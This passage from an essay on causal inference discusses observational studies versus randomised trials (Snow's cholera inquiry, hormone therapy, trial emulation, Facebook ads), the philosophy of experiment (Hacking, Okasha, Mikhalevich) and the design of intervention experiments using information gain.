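| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

The comparison is imperfect because Snow didn't know how many houses each company served in the streets they shared. He divided the deaths by all the houses each company served anywhere, so the ratio partly reflects differences between districts. As another check, he compared the epidemics of 1849 and 1854. Deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the districts that the Southwark and Vauxhall company served alone, and fell from 3,905 to 2,547 in the districts the companies shared.

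Snow is more famous for the Broad Street pump in Soho, where cholera killed over 500 people in about ten days in 1854. He found that most of the dead had lived near the pump. A nearby workhouse with its own well lost only 5 of its 535 inmates, and none of the men at the local brewery died. The parish removed the pump handle at Snow's urging. This intervention was the least informative part of the inquiry, because the outbreak was already fading and Snow admitted he couldn't tell whether the water was still dangerous.

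The inference from the water companies assumes that a household's supplier had no connection with anything else that affected its risk. Mikhalevich thinks this is reasonable because supply didn't follow social class. She also considers the objection that Snow found only a correlation, since he couldn't show how water transmits the disease. Her reply is that if he had assigned the water himself, at random, he would have got the same figures and known no more about the mechanism. This seems right. The lodger knew nothing about wiring and still found out which switch worked the lamp. (Whether Snow's inquiry deserves the name "experiment" is a separate dispute.)

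### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Each of these methods works if its assumptions hold. One way to find out how often they do is to compare observational estimates with randomised trials of the same question.

Hormone therapy after the menopause is the standard warning about relying on observational data to answer causal questions. Doctors prescribed it for symptoms such as hot flushes, and several observational studies suggested that it also protected the heart. In the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest, women taking hormones had a 45% lower risk of cardiovascular disease, according to *Estrogen Receptor and Vascular Aging*. A 1998 analysis pooled the observational studies and estimated that women taking combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of other women. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomised over 16,000 women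 to the combined therapy or a placebo, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so the therapy appeared to raise the risk by 29%.

A common explanation is confounding, because the women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off. But the trial also enrolled different women. Their ages ranged from 50 to 79, with a mean of 63, according to *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, and many began treatment long after the menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risk of heart disease as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past the menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for the rest. Subgroup results are less reliable than the overall result, so these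 figures don't establish that hormones protect younger women.

The older analyses also had a flaw. They compared current users with everyone else, which can overlook women who have a heart attack soon after starting therapy and then stop. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, comparing women who started combined therapy with similar women who didn't and counting from the start of treatment, as a trial would. They estimated a hazard ratio of 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are much less favorable to the therapy than a 45% reduction. So part of the disagreement arose because the older analyses addressed a different question from the one the trial answered.

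### Copying trials with insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project applied that lesson to 32 drug trials, which it tried to reproduce using three American databases of insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). For each trial, the team wrote a corresponding protocol and registered it before looking at outcomes. They then paired patients with similar estimated probabilities of getting the drug, based on more than 100 recorded characteristics.

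This often worked well. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio in the raw claims data was 0.57. Matching brought it to 0.82, close to the trial's result of 0.87. The team also made predictions for two trials before they reported, and both predictions were consistent with the results. But for IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the team's estimate of 1.13 suggested harm, while the trial found a benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.85.

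The team chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so these results are better than one should expect in general. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 such pairs from 49 studies, including the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, and found a weaker correlation (*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*).

| | Pairs | Correlation with trial results | Difference small enough to be chance |
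|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Closer copies of the trial | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Looser copies | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Closer copies of the trial | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

In both projects, the closer copies agreed better with the trial results. The RCT-DUPLICATE team divided its pairs into closer and looser only after seeing the results, which is a reason for caution, but the 2026 review found the same pattern in a larger set using much the same criteria. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three differences accounted for most of the disagreement in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data don't capture it; trials that made patients stop an existing medicine; and slow-acting drugs, which ordinary patients often stop taking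 too soon. They searched 1,024 possible models to explain 29 data points, so the exact list may not apply to other studies. Still, if they are roughly right, hidden confounding was a smaller problem in these studies than many critics feared.

Observational studies and trials can agree on average while disagreeing about individual drugs, so the average doesn't help a doctor deciding about one drug. In the 2026 review, observational estimates were on average only 3% lower than trial estimates, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an earlier survey of 29 reviews, also found little difference on average, but in 17.6% of comparisons the two kinds of study differed significantly and in opposite directions.

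### Advertising on Facebook

Facebook is a good place to test whether richer data can replace an experiment. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer studied 663 randomised advertising experiments that ran on the site between November 2019 and March 2020. (Moakler worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.) In each one, a control group could not see the advertisement. The researchers set the control group aside and tried to recover the experiment's result by comparing the remaining users who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. They could adjust for over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely the person was to respond.

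One method grouped users by their estimated probability of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, predicted that probability and the outcome, and corrected for some errors in both predictions. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the advertisement raised the number of people who took an action.

| | Experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by probability |
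|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Mid-stage actions, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late-stage actions, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimate differed significantly from the experiment's about three quarters of the time. An advertiser who relied on it could easily think a campaign was several times as effective as it was. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and it doesn't keep most of the information that decides the winner, so the data lacked the most important columns even though it had five thousand others.

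The contrast with the drug studies makes some sense. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs may be close to indifferent, whereas Facebook's system selects people partly because they seem likely to respond. More careful targeting makes it harder to find comparable people who didn't get the treatment.

### Using other people's experiments

Often the easiest way to learn what an intervention does is to read about someone who has already tried it. Suppose an exercise trial in the next town found an effect of 0.3 for people under 50 and 0.1 for older people. Half that town was under 50, so the average effect was 0.2. If only a fifth of the mayor's residents are under 50, she should expect an average effect of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

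This avoids confounding within the trial, but it requires the further assumption that age is the only difference between the towns that changes the effect of exercise. The average effect in the hormone trial, for example, comes from women with a mean age of 63 and may not apply to a woman of 51. Published experiments are also a biased selection, because researchers are more likely to write up the ones that worked.

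Language models learn mostly from text, much of which reports experiments. Fokoué nevertheless argues that they are limited to association, the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, because they learn to predict the next word from the words before it. In his view, any system that learns only from observational data, including virtually all current language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and any causal reasoning it seems to do comes from regularities in its training data.

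The argument conflates words with the variables they describe. A model in training does only observe words, but those words may report an intervention on hormones, such as "a trial randomised 16,000 women and found more heart disease among those taking hormones". The theorem that observations don't determine the effects of interventions concerns a learner whose data contain only observations of the variables in question. It doesn't apply to a student or a machine that reads the results of a trial. Libraries contain a lot of the "supplementary causal knowledge" for which Fokoué himself makes an exception.

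He has a point about reliability. The same library contains the 1998 estimate of 0.66 and the trial's 1.29, and for years many more texts gave estimates like the first. Next-word prediction doesn't by itself reward a model for giving the trial more weight. The model has to learn that randomisation matters, either from the text it is trained on or from later training.

A model can also learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert who changed each variable in a small system to see its effect, then used the results to reach a goal. The network never acted during training, but when given new systems to act on, it experimented and then exploited causal links that the researchers had kept out of all the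 recordings. It had learned the method passively, though it still had to intervene on each new system to learn how that system worked. The researchers also found that a language model could follow such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell a study's real abstract from a version with an altered finding. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. This suggests that a literature contains usable information about experiments the reader hasn't seen, though choosing between two abstracts is easier than predicting a result without being given options. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) had models place objects on a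 machine to find out which ones switched it on. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but worse when two had to be present, even with equally good evidence. Newer models may do better, but the error is natural for a learner that has read many descriptions of single causes.

### When the assumptions are in doubt

An assumption doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful. When sceptics suggested in the 1950s that some hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking itself is harmless, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name a plausible candidate, so researchers didn't need to run an experiment that assigned teenagers to smoke.

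That reasoning works because the association is enormous. It would help little with the hormone studies, where a trait one and a half times as common in one group as in the other could create the apparent benefit. The mayor can likewise conclude that the effect of exercise is 0.2 only if she trusts her graph. If she doubts that exercise works only through tiredness, she knows only that the effect is between −0.2 and 0.8. A chemist who has just made a new compound has no records to adjust, because nobody has taken it. The mayor and the chemist could look for a raffle, a river or an old trial that bears on the question. If there isn't one, and they doubt the assumptions, somebody will have to intervene.

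## Whether intervening gives better evidence than watching

When a question can be answered either by watching or by intervening, many scientists would choose to intervene because they think experiments give better evidence. Francis Bacon argued as early as 1620 that people learn more about nature by interfering with it than by leaving it alone. In 1831 the astronomer John Herschel defined observation as noticing facts as they occur, and experiment as putting causes we control into action and noticing the effects. Boyd and Matthiessen quote these definitions in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*. They say the core of Herschel's distinction has survived, but deny that the distinction shows which method is better.

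### Creating phenomena

The best-known modern defence of experiment is *Representing and Intervening* (1983), by the philosopher Ian Hacking. In the chapter *The creation of phenomena*, Hacking argues that experimenters often create the phenomena that theories then explain. By a phenomenon he means a noticeable effect that occurs regularly. Philosophers before him had usually treated an experiment as a way to check a theory against existing facts.

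One of his examples is the Hall effect. In 1879 Edwin Hall, a graduate student, passed a current through a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field. He found a small voltage across the strip, at right angles to both the current and the field. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, Hall's teacher Henry Rowland had tried an almost identical arrangement without success, and a standard work of 1872 described a similar experiment as showing that no such effect existed.

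Hacking concludes that the effect did not exist in a pure state until Hall made the equipment work. He doesn't mean that Hall created electrons or the laws they obey. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes his later remark that he thought people had created the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) "in a pure state", but never thought they had created electrons.

The words "in a pure state" matter because something like the Hall effect was happening long before 1879, as the Earth's magnetic field deflected currents in the upper atmosphere. But it was mixed up with other processes there, and nobody had any reason to pick it out.

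Hacking also thinks that intervening helps people trust their instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains this with his microscope example. A biologist may wonder whether the microscope itself produced what she sees. If she injects fluid into a cell and the cell changes shape as she expected, she has more reason to trust the microscope. In *Observation* (1983), another chapter of the book, he adds that the hard part of an experiment is often getting the equipment to show an effect reliably, rather than observing and reporting it.

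He later applied this reasoning to astronomy, declaring in 1989 that "astronomy is not a natural science at all" because astronomers can't create phenomena. This is hard to accept, since Kepler found good evidence for his laws of planetary motion from observation alone.

### Making an F or meeting one

Okasha (2011), in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws*, gives a more precise reason for preferring experiments. He considers laws of the form "all F are G", such as "all impure water boils above 100°C". An experimenter can add impurities to pure water and then measure its boiling point, while an observer has to come across something that is both F and G. Okasha argues that only the experimenter's result is guaranteed to make the law more probable.

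An invented example shows how the observer's result can even count against the law. A potter inherits a shelf of clay tiles and a sack of the raw clay they were made from. All the clay came from one quarry, either North or South, and she thinks the two are equally likely. North clay always turns red when fired. South clay turns red only if it contains enough iron, which half of it does. So the law "all fired pieces of this clay are red" is true if the clay is North and false if it is South. She also knows that the previous owner would have fired 10% of the tiles if the clay was North and 40% if it was South, without regard to iron.

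She picks a tile at random, and it is fired and red. The chance of picking such a tile was 10% if the law is true and 20% if it is false. If she started with even odds, the probability of the law is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3. The tile has made the law less likely even though it fits the law.

Suppose she fires a lump from the sack instead of picking a tile, and it turns red. That result was certain if the law is true and had a 50% chance if it is false, so the probability of the law rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

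The difference arises because the potter learns two things from the previous owner's tile. Its colour favours North by 2 to 1, but the fact that he fired it favours South by 4 to 1, because fired tiles are four times as common if the clay is South. Overall, the tile favours South by 2 to 1. When she fires a lump herself, she learns nothing about how many tiles he fired, so only the colour counts.

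Okasha argues generally that people have to take account of everything they learn, including anything beyond the prediction they were checking. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, in which four men leave a party and the hypothesis is that each takes somebody else's hat. If we learn only that the first three did so, the hypothesis becomes more likely. But if we learn that the first took the second's hat, the second took the third's and the third took the first's, the hypothesis must be false, because the only hat left for the fourth man is his own.

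One objection is that the order in which someone learns two facts shouldn't matter. If the potter first notices that the tile is fired, the probability of the law falls from 1/2 to 1/5. It then rises to 1/3 when she sees that the tile is red, the same final value as before. Okasha agrees, but replies that making something F is different from learning that it is F. The potter knew the lump was unfired before she put it in the kiln, and Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of a claim she was certain was false.

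That reply is slightly hasty, because "unfired at noon" and "fired by evening" are compatible, and a Bayesian could assign a probability to each. But his conclusion still holds, because whether the potter lights her kiln today is unrelated to which quarry the clay came from. The probability of the law is therefore still 1/2 when she opens the door to look.

### An F found first and tested afterwards

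Mikhalevich replies that scientists don't have to create the F themselves. If they already know that something is F and then find that it is G, she argues, the result supports the law just as well. Many experiments work this way. To find out whether socially intelligent animals are also good at causal reasoning, researchers test animals that earlier studies have shown to be socially intelligent, rather than engineering one.

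Whether this works for the potter depends on how she finds her tile. Suppose the previous owner put some of his fired tiles in a closed box marked "fired", and she takes one out without seeing how many there are. She learns nothing about how often he fired tiles, so the probability of the law stays at 1/2. If the tile is red, the probability rises to 2/3, as it would if she had fired a lump herself.

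| How the potter gets a fired piece | Probability of the law before she sees the colour | Probability after she sees red |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a tile from the shelf at random and finds it is fired | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Fires a lump from the sack | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Takes a tile from the "fired" box | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Takes a tile from the box, but the owner fired only iron-rich clay | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first three rows, seeing red doubles the odds in favour of the law. So Mikhalevich is right that a found F can test the law as well as a made one. But she says it is enough to discover F first and test for G afterwards, and the first row shows that this isn't quite true if we count from the beginning. The way the potter finds the tile also has to be uninformative about the law.

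Okasha had already conceded much of this. He imagines an ornithologist who wants to test whether all ravens are black and goes to a sanctuary that contains only ravens. Before seeing the next bird's colour, the ornithologist knows it will be a raven, so a black one must support the law. Okasha calls this a rudimentary experiment.

Okasha says something similar about Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition to the island of Príncipe. Einstein had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers could detect this only during a solar eclipse. (Mikhalevich mistakenly describes a lunar eclipse and a measurement of parallax.) Eddington deliberately went where he could test the prediction, and Okasha counts that as an experiment even though Eddington didn't move the Sun or the stars. Mikhalevich thinks the word "rudimentary" undervalues the planning and skill such work takes. By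 this point they mostly disagree about what to call an experiment.

### What else may differ

The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. Suppose the previous owner could recognise iron-rich clay and fired nothing else. Every tile in the box would then be red, whichever quarry it came from, and the potter could take out a hundred without learning anything about whether the clay always turns red. The iron here is a confounder, and a confounder can make found Fs differ from made ones.

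If she fires ten random lumps from the sack and they all turn red, the probability of the law rises to 99.9%, because the chance of ten reds from South clay is 1 in 1,024. She doesn't need to know that iron matters, or even that the previous owner was choosing his clay. But if she picks lumps that look rich in iron, she will repeat his selection and ruin the test.

Mikhalevich could accept all this, because she thinks the essential feature of an experiment is control rather than intervention. On her provisional definition, an experimenter deliberately puts herself in a position to isolate the phenomenon and control for confounders. She might do this by physically changing something, by finding a natural experiment (as Snow did with London's water companies), or by analysing the data. If the previous owner had fired a few iron-poor tiles, the potter could measure the iron in each tile and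 compare tiles with similar amounts. But he didn't fire any, so she can't learn what would happen to iron-poor clay by analysing his tiles.

Boyd and Matthiessen accept that random assignment has the advantage of dealing with confounders nobody has thought of, and they add that this matters most where researchers know least about the possible confounders. Astronomers studying how galaxies with active centres differ from others chose a comparison group of similar shape and brightness. This seems reasonable in a field where people understand the main influences fairly well. Matching is less reliable for the potter, who may never have heard of iron and so wouldn't know to match for it.

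### Baboons and black holes

Mikhalevich thinks intervention mainly adds convenience. One of her examples comes from Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who spent years watching baboons in Botswana's Okavango Delta. Each baboon has a rank, and lower-ranking baboons usually make submissive calls when higher-ranking ones threaten them. Cheney and Seyfarth came to believe that baboons keep track of each other's ranks. To test this, they recorded individual calls and rearranged them so that a high-ranking baboon seemed to be submitting to a low-ranking one. Bystanders who couldn't see the callers looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when they heard this than when the calls matched the ranks.

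Mikhalevich argues that the researchers would have had evidence with the same logical structure if they had happened to see enough real reversals of rank, and that using recordings only meant they didn't have to wait for them.

This probably understates what the recordings did. A real reversal usually has a cause, such as an injury to the high-ranking baboon or her rival having just gained an ally, and bystanders might stare at the injury or the fight. The recordings let Cheney and Seyfarth change which calls went together without changing those circumstances. An observer could look for natural reversals free of such distractions, but she would have to recognise every distraction that mattered.

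Mikhalevich's other main example is LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States that measure gravitational waves, which are tiny stretches and squeezes of space. Each detector is several kilometres long, and the two are 3,000 kilometres apart, so a local disturbance is unlikely to affect both in the same way. In 2015 they detected waves from two black holes colliding, as Einstein's theory had predicted. The physicists controlled their measurements very carefully, but they did nothing to the black holes. Mikhalevich answers the possible objection that building the detectors was itself an intervention by arguing that, by the same reasoning, observing something through a pair of glasses would be an experiment on it.

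LIGO supports her argument better than the baboon example does. The physicists knew what signal a black hole collision should produce and could check for local sources of noise, so they would have gained little by causing a collision themselves.

Even when intervening is only more convenient than watching, the convenience affects how much evidence people get. In the version where the previous owner ignored iron, if the law is false, each lump the potter fires has a one in two chance of showing it, compared with one in five for each tile she picks from the shelf. After ten tries, the chance that she still hasn't found a counterexample is about 0.1% with lumps and 11% with tiles. Mikhalevich calls such advantages practical rather than epistemic, but they still matter to a potter who has to decide by Friday whether to buy the quarry.

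### Control over a typical specimen

In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy defend the traditional view, but only for experiments that test a hypothesis. In their account, the best experiments combine control with the use of a specimen. Control means isolating an object from its surroundings, changing only the properties of interest, and being able to do it again. A specimen is a typical example of whatever the hypothesis is about, which the researcher has chosen without bias.

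Their main example is Isaac Newton's experiment with two prisms, from the 1660s. Most people at the time thought white light was uniform and a prism altered it to produce colours. Newton let a beam of sunlight through a hole in his shutter and spread it into a spectrum with one prism. A second hole let through only a small part of the spectrum, which a second prism bent onto a screen. He could turn the first prism to choose which part reached the second. If white light were uniform, the spot on the screen should have stayed in the same place. It moved because some colours bend more than others, and Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of colours.

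The sunlight at Newton's window was a specimen because it was ordinary, so his result applied to sunlight in general. He could also vary the angle in small steps and repeat each measurement, and he learned both that the light bent and by how much. Currie and Levy think natural experiments rarely allow this. Parasitic plants, for example, evolved independently several times, and biologists can compare the lineages to see whether parasitism goes with faster molecular evolution. But the lineages differ in many other ways, and biologists can't produce more of them. Currie and Levy accept that a natural experiment with enough finely varied cases would be close to a real experiment.

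Boyd and Matthiessen doubt that anyone can say in general how often nature does this. Mass extinctions are rare, but cosmic rays reach the Earth continuously, at a higher rate than physicists could readily match. They propose comparing methods by how many hypotheses each can reliably tell apart. They argue that this number depends on how clear the signal is, how well researchers understand the background noise and how much the conditions vary. For example, an astronomer can make a star's signal clearer by leaving the telescope's shutter open longer, without intervening on the star.

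They also give cases in which watching is better. Dian Fossey left the gorillas she studied undisturbed because interfering would have changed the behaviour she wanted to see. Currie and Levy can explain this case, since gorillas made untypical by an experiment no longer serve as specimens. But even a careful experiment that sets a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, and so provides no information about what those causes are. If the mayor decides who exercises by shuffling names, the results can't show her whether working hours normally decide it, though her survey might if she asked about hours.

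A defender of experiments can still say that they would be better in principle if people could do them. Astrophysicists, for example, would surely learn something from making galaxies collide. Boyd and Matthiessen reply that a method nobody can use has no bearing on which method a scientist should choose. They are right about the choice of method, but the comparison can still help people decide how confident to be in the results. If an ideal experiment would have ruled out a confounder that the available observations don't, that confounder is still a reason for doubt, even if nobody could have done better.

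The line between observation and experiment is also hard to draw. The lecture notes for *What Is This Thing Called Science?* (2020), a course taught by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, arrange investigations on a scale from passive observation, through planned observation and telescopes, to mixing chemicals and building particle accelerators. LIGO is hard to place even on this scale, because it uses an enormous apparatus but doesn't manipulate the black holes.

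### Evidence about the past

To explain how scientists study particular past events, Mikhalevich draws on the philosopher Carol Cleland. Cleland argued in 2002 that experimental scientists typically test regularities by predicting the effects of causes, while historical scientists start with effects and look for a cause in the distant past. Historical scientists search for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one available explanation over its rivals.

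The extinction of the dinosaurs shows why intervening doesn't always give better evidence. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from about the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Geologists later found quartz grains in the same layer with a pattern of damage typical of violent impacts. If we could crash an asteroid into a similar planet, we would learn what asteroids can do, but we would still need the clay to find out whether one hit the Earth 66 million years ago.

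Historical scientists rely on other people's interventions. Geologists recognised the damaged quartz partly because they had seen the same pattern at nuclear test sites. So even if Cleland is right that historical scientists reason differently, they may need experiments to interpret what they find.

### Things that never happen unless somebody makes them happen

Mikhalevich grants that intervention has a second advantage, access, but argues that instruments can provide it too. Biochemists once had to purify a substance and study it in a test tube to see what it did. Radioactive tracers reduced the need for such intervention by letting biochemists follow the same processes in much less purified material, closer to conditions in a living cell.

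But instruments can only detect what happens. In 1925 Einstein predicted that at a low enough temperature, the atoms of a gas would collect in a single quantum state. In 1995 physicists in Colorado produced this state by cooling rubidium atoms to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Even empty space is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As far as anyone knows, no natural gas gets cold enough, so better telescopes would not have found one to test the prediction on.

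Mikhalevich accepts that some phenomena would never occur on Earth without intervention, but she points out that if they are merely unlikely, producing them is just more convenient than waiting. The rubidium gas seems to be one that would not occur naturally however long we waited. Such cases are the best argument that intervention is necessary, although they cover only some questions. Researchers can also observe some things they could not produce, since some cosmic events release far more energy than any machine on Earth.

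Cases of this kind can be ordinary. For example, nobody has ever fired the potter's iron-poor clay or taken the chemist's new compound.

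## Choosing which interventions to make

A badly chosen intervention can waste an experiment, as when the lodger flips both switches at once. That mistake is easy to spot with two switches, but bad choices are harder to spot when a biologist wants to know how several hundred genes affect one another and can run only a few dozen experiments.

### Three kinds of test

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among N variables. In each experiment, the investigator randomises as many variables as she likes, independently of each other, and records all N. What she learns about any two variables depends on whether she randomised neither, one or both.

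- In a directional test, she randomises exactly one of them. If the mayor randomises exercise and sleep still varies with it, exercise affects sleep. If sleep doesn't vary with it, then either sleep affects exercise or there is no link, because randomising exercise would hide any effect of sleep on it.
- In an adjacency test, she randomises neither. This shows whether the two have a direct link, but often not which way it runs.
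- In a zero-information test, she randomises both. Coin tosses then fix both variables, so the results can't show whether either affects the other.

To be sure about a pair, she needs either a directional test and an adjacency test, or a directional test each way.

Suppose the mayor adds a third variable, mood. There are 25 ways to draw arrows among three variables without creating a loop. Say that sleep actually affects exercise, and both affect mood. She randomises exercise first and finds that mood varies with it, even among people who sleep equally well, so exercise affects mood directly. Sleep no longer varies with exercise, so either sleep affects exercise or they have no link. But among people in a good mood, those who didn't exercise are more likely to have slept well. This pattern appears when two otherwise unrelated variables both affect a third, so sleep must affect mood too. Next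 she randomises sleep and finds that exercise varies with it, so the two experiments leave only one of the 25 graphs.

Eberhardt and colleagues show that if an investigator randomises one variable at a time, N−1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N variables, when N is greater than two. She needs all N−1 in the worst case, where every variable is directly linked to every other, because observation then reveals the links but not their directions. If she never randomises two of the variables, she may be unable to tell which of them affects the other, so she can skip only one.

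### Randomising several variables at once

She can do much better if she randomises several variables together. Here is a list of experiments for eight genes, numbered 0 to 7.

| | Genes she randomises | Genes she leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Experiment 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| Experiment 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Experiment 4 | none | all |

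She makes the list by writing the genes' numbers in binary, from 000 to 111. In experiment 1 she randomises the genes whose first digit is 1, in experiment 2 those whose second digit is 1, and in experiment 3 those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a directional test.

Gene 7 causes a problem because she randomises it in all of the first three experiments. If gene 2 doesn't respond to gene 7, she can't tell whether gene 2 affects gene 7 or the two have no link. She can tell from the fourth experiment, in which she only observes. With seven genes, numbered 0 to 6, the problem doesn't arise and she can stop after three experiments.

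Eberhardt and colleagues show that log₂(N) + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough for N variables, and that the worst case requires that many. For eight variables, that means four experiments, compared with seven if she randomises one variable at a time. Their formula gives five if she can randomise at most two at once. With 1,024 variables, she would need 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

The saving comes from testing many pairs together. An experiment that randomises four of the eight genes is a directional test for 16 of the 28 pairs, whereas one that randomises a single gene tests only seven. But the 11 experiments would each randomise 512 variables, and a cell might not survive that much interference with its genes.

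### What the bounds assume

Eberhardt and colleagues assume that the variables have no hidden common causes or feedback, and that the way people or cells entered the sample doesn't distort the results. They also assume that the investigator knows without error which variables are independent of each other, as if every experiment had unlimited data. They describe their results as "the lowest of worst case bounds", and real investigators may need many more experiments, although someone who already knows part of the graph may need fewer.

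Model C, in which working hours affect both exercise and sleep, breaks the first assumption. If the mayor could rule out hidden causes, only A and B could explain the correlation in her survey, and she could find out which was right by randomising exercise. Because C is possible, she may have to randomise sleep as well. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments are always enough for N variables when there may be hidden causes. If they are right, two experiments would be enough for the mayor.

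Feedback makes the choice harder. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, give the example of global warming, which thaws permafrost and so releases greenhouse gases that cause more warming. Other environmental factors may affect both the warming and the thaw. Xu and Zhang prove that hidden causes and feedback together can require more and larger experiments than feedback alone.

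Xu and Zhang's method includes the do-see test, which compares what happens when people see a variable take a value with what happens when they set it to that value. The results differ for switch B in the hallway because the housemate affects both B and the lamp. But the method can't find a hidden cause shared by two variables that also affect each other.

The assumption of unlimited data also matters, because the investigator has to choose between many small experiments and a few large ones. *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (2024) presents a method for limited samples, which considers several candidate graphs instead of relying on each independence test. In simulations with five to seven variables, all of them linked, it came close to the true graph with far fewer samples than the comparison methods. These results are encouraging, though the systems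 were small.

### Measuring an experiment in bits

These bounds count experiments as if each were equally useful. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty. He used Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer gives 0. Nobody knows an experiment's result in advance, so the expected information gain averages over the possible results. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it in a way that, for a finite list of results, comes to:

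EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − Σ_y p(y | ξ) H[p(θ | y, ξ)]

Here θ is what the investigator wants to know, ξ is the experiment and y is its result. The first term is her current uncertainty about θ, and the second is the uncertainty she expects to have after the experiment.

Suppose the mayor thinks models A, B and C are equally likely. Her entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If she randomises exercise in a large enough trial, sleep has a one in three chance of responding, which would leave her certain that A is correct. Otherwise B and C remain equally likely, and she has 1 bit of uncertainty left. The expected information gain is 1.58 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1), or 0.92 bits.

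| What the mayor does next | What it can tell apart | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys more people | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Randomises exercise | A from B and C | 0.92 bits |
| Randomises sleep | B from A and C | 0.92 bits |
| Randomises both in the same people | Nothing | 0 bits |

Randomising both variables at once is as useless as another survey, because all three models predict that exercise and sleep will then be unrelated.

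A trial in which she makes one person exercise would yield only about 0.06 bits on average, because that person has an 80% chance of sleeping well under A and a 50% chance under B or C. Her 200-person trial would yield very close to 0.92 bits, which is the limit for any trial of exercise alone, however many people she enrolled.

The gain also depends on the question. If the mayor wants to know only whether exercise affects sleep, she has to separate A from the other two models, and her uncertainty starts at 0.92 bits. Randomising exercise removes all of it, while randomising sleep removes 0.25 bits on average. She can therefore stop after randomising exercise, even if she still doesn't know which of B and C is true.

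If she does want to know which of the three models is right, she should randomise exercise and stop if sleep responds. If it doesn't, she should randomise sleep. The expected number of experiments is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or 1.67. Starting with sleep gives the same figure. She can't do better, because her first experiment can single out only one of the three models, and two times in three she will need a second.

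Unequal beliefs would break the tie. If she thought A had a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, randomising exercise would be worth 1 bit and randomising sleep 0.81, so she should start with exercise.

### Fixed and adaptive designs

The table for the eight genes is a fixed design, a list of experiments that the investigator chooses before she sees any results. She can run the whole list without revising it and still meet the worst-case bound. The same is true if she randomises one variable at a time.

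In an adaptive design, later experiments depend on earlier results. The mayor's sequence is adaptive because whether she randomises sleep depends on what happens when she randomises exercise. A fixed design would have her do both experiments every time. With the adaptive design she does one and two-thirds experiments on average, though she may still need both.

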